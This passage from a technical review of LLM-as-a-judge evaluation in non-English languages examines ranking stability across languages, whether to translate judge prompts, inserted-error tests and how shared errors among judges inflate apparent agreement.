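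Chung and Freienthal explain in the appendix that they calculated τ from each model's average score in each language, which is the same calculation. Yet the values they report are completely different, and the appendix is also inconsistent with the main text.

| | From the published averages | Appendix | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian and Finnish | 0.87 | −0.38 | – |
| Estonian and Hungarian | 0.83 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
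| Finnish and Hungarian | 0.83 | 0.28 | −0.17 |

The appendix reports five reversed pairs between Estonian and Finnish, five between Estonian and Hungarian, and none between Finnish and Hungarian. The published averages show one reversed pair in all three comparisons. Sampling error can't explain the difference. With another 100 dialogues per model, the top two or the bottom two models might well swap places, but even if both pairs swapped, τ would still be 0.73.

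The judge ranked the models' coherence in nearly the same order in all three languages, so the study doesn't support its main claim unless the averages themselves are wrong. Chung and Freienthal have released their data and code, so someone could find the cause of the discrepancy.

The study also had the judge guess each dialogue's settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem. On this task, the order of the models did change between languages. GPT-4.1 mini came first in Estonian, with 62% of its settings guessed correctly, Llama 3.3 70B in Finnish with 62%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in Hungarian with 75%. The published averages give a τ of only 0.14 to 0.20 between languages.

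This is still weak evidence against the judge. On the Finnish dialogues, all six judges identified the industry correctly only around 10% of the time. When they had to choose between email and chat, a junior and a senior agent, or a human and a bot, they were right 48–57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The dialogues may not have contained the information. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that the instability seems to come more from the task's difficulty than from the language, since the guesses were also poor in English. But they present the six judges' similar results as a sign that the instability isn't specific to GPT-5 mini. That comparison covered only one language and didn't include coherence, so it couldn't show whether other judges' rankings change between languages.

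Even a real change in the ranking wouldn't have proved that the judge was at fault, because some models may write one language worse than another. For example, the judge gave Mixtral's grammar 3.97 out of 4 in English, 2.32 in Finnish and 1.63 in Estonian. Such scores could come from a judge that is too harsh on Estonian or from a model that writes it badly.

To rule this out, Chung and Freienthal cite a measure of semantic similarity that stayed between 0.89 and 0.94 in all three languages. But this measures how closely one model's dialogues in a language resemble each other, so a model that wrote equally repetitive dialogues in Estonian and Finnish would score the same in both, however bad its Estonian was.

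Three native speakers rated 100 of the Estonian dialogues. They found 84% coherent and gave an average of 2.1 out of 3 for fluency, though they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.39 and 0.32). Many phrases sounded translated from English, and in some dialogues a customer wanted to return something that hadn't arrived yet. Chung and Freienthal don't report these ratings by model, so readers can't use them to check the judge's ranking, even in Estonian.

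Scores near the top of the scale also limit the test. In English, all six models averaged between 2.90 and 2.99 for coherence, so there was almost no difference to rank them by. A test with more incoherent dialogues would show more clearly whether the judge can tell good dialogues from bad ones in each language.

### The language of the instructions

A firm that starts using its judge in a new language has to decide whether to translate the rubric. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* compared nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges in 27 languages, most African. It collected more than a million scores for translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to math problems.

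Translating the judges' instructions raised Gemma's average score on the same texts by 0.83 points out of 5 but lowered Aya's by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 points in Yoruba. Most of the texts were references that deserved high scores, so Gemma's scores probably became more accurate and Aya's less accurate.

Ratings by speakers of African languages, from the SSA-MTE translation data, support this. The table shows Spearman correlations between the judges' scores and people's.

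| | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions, judge told it is an expert translator | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| English instructions, judge told which language it is scoring | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Translated instructions | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Judge translates the text into English first | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Translated instructions gave Gemma its best result and Aya its worst. But native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, including the French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian ones. A badly translated Yoruba prompt could explain some of Aya's drop.

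Telling the judge it is an expert also gave the highest average correlation with human ratings, 0.48 across three sets. Two of those sets cover only English summaries and translations between high-resource languages, so the study has no human ratings to check its summary, question-answering or mathematics scores in African languages.

The researchers also tested whether judges agree on which prompting strategies score highest. For each pair of judges, they ranked the strategies by each judge's average score and correlated the two rankings. On translations, the average correlation was 0.46 for high-resource languages and 0.04 for low-resource ones. They interpret this as a loss of stability in low-resource languages, but their other results don't fit this interpretation well.

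| | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-to-mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Summaries | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Answers to questions | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The study defined the four groups itself. On translations, judges agreed almost as well for Hausa and Swahili, the low-to-mid group, as for high-resource languages. They hardly agreed at all for Catalan and Persian, the only languages in the middle group with translations. On summaries and answers to questions, they barely agreed even in high-resource languages. Only seven of the nine strategies applied to translations, so a few changes in rank can move these correlations a lot. There is better support for the more general finding that a prompt that works well with one judge may not work with another, in any language.

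The translations in high-resource languages were also all references, which scored close to the maximum, while many of those in African languages came from translation systems and varied in quality. Differences between languages explained 32.5% of the variance in translation scores, but only 3.0% when the researchers left out the system translations. So most of the apparent effect of language may come from real differences in translation quality between languages.

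Stable scores across languages did not reliably show which prompt was best. Asking the judge to reason step by step gave the least variation between languages, but the researchers didn't use that strategy on translations, where scores varied most. On summaries alone, it had a negligible advantage over adding examples to the prompt.

Other studies found that English instructions are usually enough. When Liu and colleagues translated Jev's instructions into 22 languages, its accuracy on exam answers changed from 89.4% to 89.2%, and the prompts became about 14% longer. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers English, Spanish and Basque, concludes that English instructions are often better, even for judges fine-tuned in another language. Chung and Freienthal had a native speaker translate their prompt into Estonian, and the coherence ranking stayed the same. They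 report that scores differed by less than 0.05 points, but two models' average coherence scores fell by 0.10 and 0.11.

English instructions are therefore a reasonable default, but some judges, such as Gemma, do better with translated ones. A firm needs some ratings in the new language to find out which work better for its own judge.

### Translating the conversations

A firm could also translate its Yoruba conversations into English and have the judge score the translations. In the African translation data, all four judges' scores correlated less with human scores when the judges translated first than when they were given English instructions. However, each judge translated and scored in the same response, so a judge that understood Yoruba poorly would have scored its own mistranslation. A separate translation system might do better, but it could also make a clumsy or rude reply sound better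 before the judge sees it.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a judge's scores for answers in their original language with its scores for English translations of those answers. The scores were similar for high- and mid-resource languages. Translating the Zulu answers into English made the scores more extreme and made the models look more willing to endorse limits on rights. The comparison doesn't show which scores are more accurate, because the difference could come from errors in the translation or in the judge's reading of Zulu.

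A firm can make better use of its existing ratings by translating in the other direction. It can translate its rated English conversations into Yoruba, run the judge on them and treat the English ratings as correct. The firm can then estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in Yoruba, much as Liu and colleagues measured Jev's errors with an answer key. If the judge marks 70% of the bad conversations as failures in English but only 50% in Yoruba, the firm can use the 50% figure to correct its Yoruba pass rate.

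Someone who reads Yoruba still has to check the translations, though this takes less time than rating a large sample of new conversations. The estimate also assumes that messages from Yoruba-speaking customers resemble translated messages from English-speaking ones. If Yoruba-speaking customers have different standards, as in World B, the English ratings will be wrong for them however good the translation is.

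## Inserted errors and agreement among evaluators as substitutes for ratings

A firm can translate rated conversations to get texts in the new language whose quality it already knows. It can also damage a text on purpose. The damaged version is worse than the original and should get a lower score, so the firm doesn't need to know how good the original was.

### How to run the test

Suppose the software firm has 100 Yoruba conversations and nobody to rate them. In one, the assistant promises a refund of 15,000 naira and repeats the amount in its last message. The firm would proceed as follows.

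1. Copy the conversation and change the last amount to 50,000, so that the assistant contradicts itself.
2. Check that the change really made the conversation worse and that everything else stayed the same.
3. Make a second copy with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different invoice number wherever the old one appears.
4. Run the judge on all three versions.
5. Repeat this with other conversations and other kinds of error, and count how often the score falls.

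If the score falls for 60 of the 100 damaged copies and 25 of the 100 harmless ones, the judge is reacting to the damage, but in fewer than 60 cases, because some of those scores would have fallen after any edit.

### What judges miss

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in English. GPT-4 Turbo answered several hundred prompts, then damaged its answers in 22 ways, for example by misspelling words, reversing a fact, ignoring part of the request or getting a sum wrong. Students checked every damaged answer, because the model sometimes made a different error from the one requested, or described an error without inserting it. The final set had 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless rewrites.

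On average, the judges missed more than half of the inserted errors. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge when there was no reference answer, changed its score after an edit.

| Prompt | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 27% | 33% | 29% | 78% | 17% |
| Explanation and score | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
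| Explanation and score, with a rubric | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 4% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simpler prompts detect errors better than a detailed rubric. The last column makes this doubtful, because with the second prompt the judge also changed 29% of its scores after harmless edits. If we subtract each prompt's false alarms, the rubric does better than the second prompt on everything except long-form writing. The rubric also used a scale of only 1 to 3, so a small loss of quality often couldn't change the score.

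Llama 3 70B shows even more clearly why the harmless edits are necessary. When it had a correct answer to compare with, it marked down most answers, whether or not they were damaged. It gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites and at most 5% of the damaged answers in any category. Testing it on damaged answers alone would have made it look excellent at detecting errors.

### Damage in 122 languages

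Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, extended the idea to other languages. In one part of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote answers in seven languages and then inserted words from other languages into them. Native speakers among the researchers checked that the insertions were convincing. Accuracy, measured as how often a judge preferred the clean answer, ranged from 54% for GPT-3.5, close to guessing, to 98% for a judge built on Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o, which had written the answers, reached only 69%.

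Another part covers 122 languages, using human-translated reading tests that each have a passage, a question and possible answers. The researchers damaged tests by combining a passage, a question and answers from different tests, using the same combinations in every language. Judges then scored the intact and shuffled versions.

The less digital text a language had, the closer the scores for intact and shuffled tests tended to be, with intact tests scoring lower and shuffled ones higher. Prometheus 2, an open judge, gave one shuffled test 1 out of 5 in English and 5 in Amharic. Its Amharic response praised the passage for supporting the question. It also gave an intact test 5 in English and 1 in Malayalam. A firm that saw only the average score might miss this, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

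To summarise the results, Son and colleagues divide a judge's score gap in each language by its largest gap, then average across languages. Commercial judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open ones rarely exceeded 0.6. But a judge with an equally tiny gap in every language would score 1, so a firm should also check the size of the gaps.

### Flaws in whole conversations

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on multi-turn conversations with inserted flaws. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same scientific or financial documents. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant makes a single mistake in one turn, such as contradicting itself, forgetting an instruction or inventing an answer that the documents don't contain. In the other, the assistant handles the same difficulty well, so a judge can't find the flawed conversation just by looking for a hard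 question. To get credit, the judge must name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 21 judges and GPT-5.5 second. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 hardly changed (Spearman 0.98). A firm should therefore avoid testing a judge on errors that the same model inserted.

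The ranking of judges also depends on the task. When the judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10, their ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from pairwise comparisons. A judge that compares conversations well may do less well at scoring them one at a time, which is what the software firm's judge does.

### Checking the damage without a speaker

GPT-5.5 also checked the RankJudge conversations and rejected 379 of 1,200 pairs. The researchers then read 120 of the pairs that remained after further filtering and found problems in 17 (about one in seven), such as a second flaw or a flaw that fitted more than one type. These conversations were in English. The share of problem pairs left after such a check would probably be higher in Yoruba, since the models in *M-GATE*'s grammar tests mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences.

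A firm with no speaker of the language can stick to errors that a program can verify. It can swap the assistant's replies between conversations, delete the message that answers the customer's question, or change an amount. Nobody has to read Amharic to know that a passage about one subject and a question about another don't belong together. A judge that can't detect such crude errors is clearly unfit for the language, but it might still miss a wrong tone mark or an insulting form of address even if it detects them all.

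The firm could also insert subtler errors in English and translate both the original and the altered version, but someone who reads Yoruba would have to check that the translation system hadn't corrected the errors or added others.

### Artificial and real errors

Even well-designed inserted errors don't measure the judge's specificity, because a score can fall from 5 to 4 and still be a pass. The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors, as specificity did in the earlier example of rude and polite answers. With the prompt that asked for an explanation and a score, GPT-4 Turbo would detect 49% of failures if four fifths were writing errors and one fifth were reasoning errors, but 69% if the proportions were reversed. An inserted-error test can't show which mix matches real failures, because the tester chose the errors.

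Errors that models make naturally can also differ between languages. For its mathematics questions, MM-Eval used wrong solutions that Qwen 2.5 72B had produced. Judges were better at rejecting these in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Son and colleagues suggest that Qwen's mistakes were cruder in those languages and so easier to spot. A judge could therefore seem more accurate in a language it understands less well.

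Some evidence suggests that overall MM-Eval scores predict how useful an evaluator will be. Son and colleagues had five reward models choose the best of 32 solutions to competition mathematics problems in several languages. The reward models' MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in their success, while scores from an English benchmark and its machine translation explained almost none. But the study tested only five models and measured success by correct answers instead of people's ratings.

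### What agreement implies when errors are independent

A firm can also compare the verdicts of several judges on its unaltered conversations. Frequent agreement shows that the judges are usually right only if their errors are independent, meaning that when one judge is wrong about a conversation, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it.

Suppose two judges are each right with probability a, on good and bad conversations alike. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

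q = a² + (1 − a)².

If they do better than chance, then

a = (1 + √(2q − 1)) / 2.

In a hypothetical example, three judges each rate 1,000 conversations, half of them good, with a true accuracy of 80%. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, all three misjudge the same 100 conversations, 50 curt but helpful and 50 polite but wrong, and each judge makes another 100 errors independently among the remaining 900.

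| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 632 |
| Two right | 384 | 237 |
| One right | 96 | 30 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 101 |
| Agreement between any two judges | 68% | 82% |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 80% | 90% |
| True accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are right | 98% | 86% |

When the judges share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is less reliable. The firm couldn't detect the shared errors from the verdicts, because three independent judges, each 90% accurate, would be expected to produce the same pattern of votes.

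### Estimating each judge's errors

Real judges differ in accuracy, and many are better at recognising good texts than bad ones. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for such cases in 1979. It treats the true label of each text as unknown and usually starts from the majority vote. It then estimates every judge's sensitivity and specificity as if those labels were correct, uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each text is good, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. If π is the share of good texts, the second step uses

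P(good | votes) ∝ π · P(vote 1 | good) · P(vote 2 | good) · P(vote 3 | good).

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the judges' errors are independent once the true label is known. The method also assumes that each judge's error rate doesn't vary among good texts or among bad ones. With three judges, it has seven unknowns: π, three sensitivities and three specificities. Three pass/fail votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data supply exactly seven numbers, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent.

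Researchers also use the method to find individual verdicts that people should check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compares it with vote entropy, which measures how evenly a panel is split. Vote entropy is zero for any unanimous panel, so it would not flag the example's 101 conversations that all three judges get wrong.

### How often judges share errors

To measure shared errors, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was ρ = 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth gives

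k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

When all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Combining the verdicts with Dawid and Skene's method didn't help. It was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, and on two other sets of sentences it came within a point of the majority vote. Using only the best judge from each family didn't make the panel more independent.

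Better judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. These three were right 91–93% of the time on RewardBench, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

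Judges of different designs also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev and a second model that outputs probabilities instead of text, and found that both agreed with ordinary LLM judges more than any of the judges agreed with the reference labels. A judge can also share errors with the assistant it is scoring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models using their own answers as the reference when grading other models overrated weaker ones, especially those from the same family, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

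### Estimates checked after a change of dataset

Hossain and colleagues tested the same judges on RewardBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs about safety. They didn't try to predict accuracy from agreement, but their figures make it possible to see how such a prediction would have turned out. If two judges have accuracy a and error correlation ρ, they agree at a rate of

q = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ).

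In the table, RewardBench is the source and PKU-SafeRLHF is the target. One estimate assumes that errors are independent (ρ = 0), and the other assumes they are as strongly correlated in the target as in the source.

| | True accuracy, source | True accuracy, target | Estimate assuming independence | Estimate using the source's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 71% | 91% | 75% |
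| Three Gemini models | 87% | 65% | 81% | 50% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 65% | 80% | 72% |

These estimates are rough because they use group averages and only 300 target pairs, but assuming independence overstates accuracy by 15 to 20 points in every group and hides nearly the whole drop in the first. Using the source's correlation works much better for the first and third groups but fails for the Gemini models. Their errors were less correlated in the target (0.32, down from 0.42), so they disagreed more often than the formula can produce at any accuracy, and its estimate of 50% is only the closest fit. A firm would need target labels to know that the correlation had changed.

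Evidence from other languages also shows that agreement between judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *M-GATE*'s translation test, the three judges' scores correlated at 0.83 with one another but at only about 0.65 with those of individual linguists, whose scores correlated at 0.71 with one another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares 42 judges with about 87,600 human labels in eight Indian languages, and argues that consensus among language models is not the same as agreement with people.

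Many researchers would need to add judges before they could use these methods. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* lists only one of the 33 papers it surveys as combining the verdicts of several judges.

### Allowing for shared errors

Some newer methods do not assume that judges are independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term to their model for each pair of judges, which lets the pair agree more or less often than independent judges would. These terms can differ between good and bad texts. The researchers fitted the model to six judges' verdicts without labels, then compared its combined verdicts with reference labels.

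| | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is correct | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The improvement is substantial, but the model still assumes that pairwise terms can describe all the dependence between judges. It also needs a larger panel, because with three judges it has 13 unknowns and only seven numbers to fit them to, while with six it has 43 unknowns and 63 numbers. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same kind of text, and they measured the accuracy of the combined verdicts, not of the model's estimates for each judge. The results therefore don't show whether it would have detected the drop in the safety data.

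*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It looks for every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' verdicts, including sets with correlated errors. For example, if two judges disagree on 30% of conversations, they can't both be 90% accurate, because at least one of them is wrong each time they disagree. A firm that requires 90% accuracy would know that at least one judge falls short, without having to assume that their errors are independent. But judges that make the same errors may never disagree often enough to set off the alarm.

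### Using a judge's confidence

A firm with only one judge can try to infer the judge's accuracy from its confidence in its verdicts. The simplest estimate is the average confidence. A common refinement uses the source ratings to choose a confidence threshold. If the judge is right 80% of the time on the source data, the firm picks the threshold that 80% of the judge's source verdicts exceed. The share of target verdicts above that threshold is the estimated accuracy on the target data.

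Both versions work only if confidence falls along with accuracy on the new data. In LeVine and colleagues' experiment, translating the summaries made the reward model more overconfident, and its accuracy fell by 6.6 points. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence fell by only about one point, so an estimate based on confidence would have missed most of the decline.

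### Using inserted errors to measure shared ones

Damaged conversations can help with the main weakness of panels, because the firm knows which version is worse. It can run three judges on its damaged Yoruba conversations and count how often they all miss the same error. If each judge misses 20% of the errors independently, all three should miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If they all miss the same error 10% of the time, the firm can't treat their agreement as three separate opinions, at least for the kinds of error it inserted.

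For this purpose, the firm has to keep the pairs that every judge gets wrong. Tang and colleagues removed all pairs on which the judges were unanimous, which makes sense for ranking judges but also hides any blind spot they all share. They also did so because a pair that every judge gets wrong is more likely to be mislabelled. In Yoruba, someone who reads the language would have to decide whether such a pair shows a blind spot or is a badly made test.
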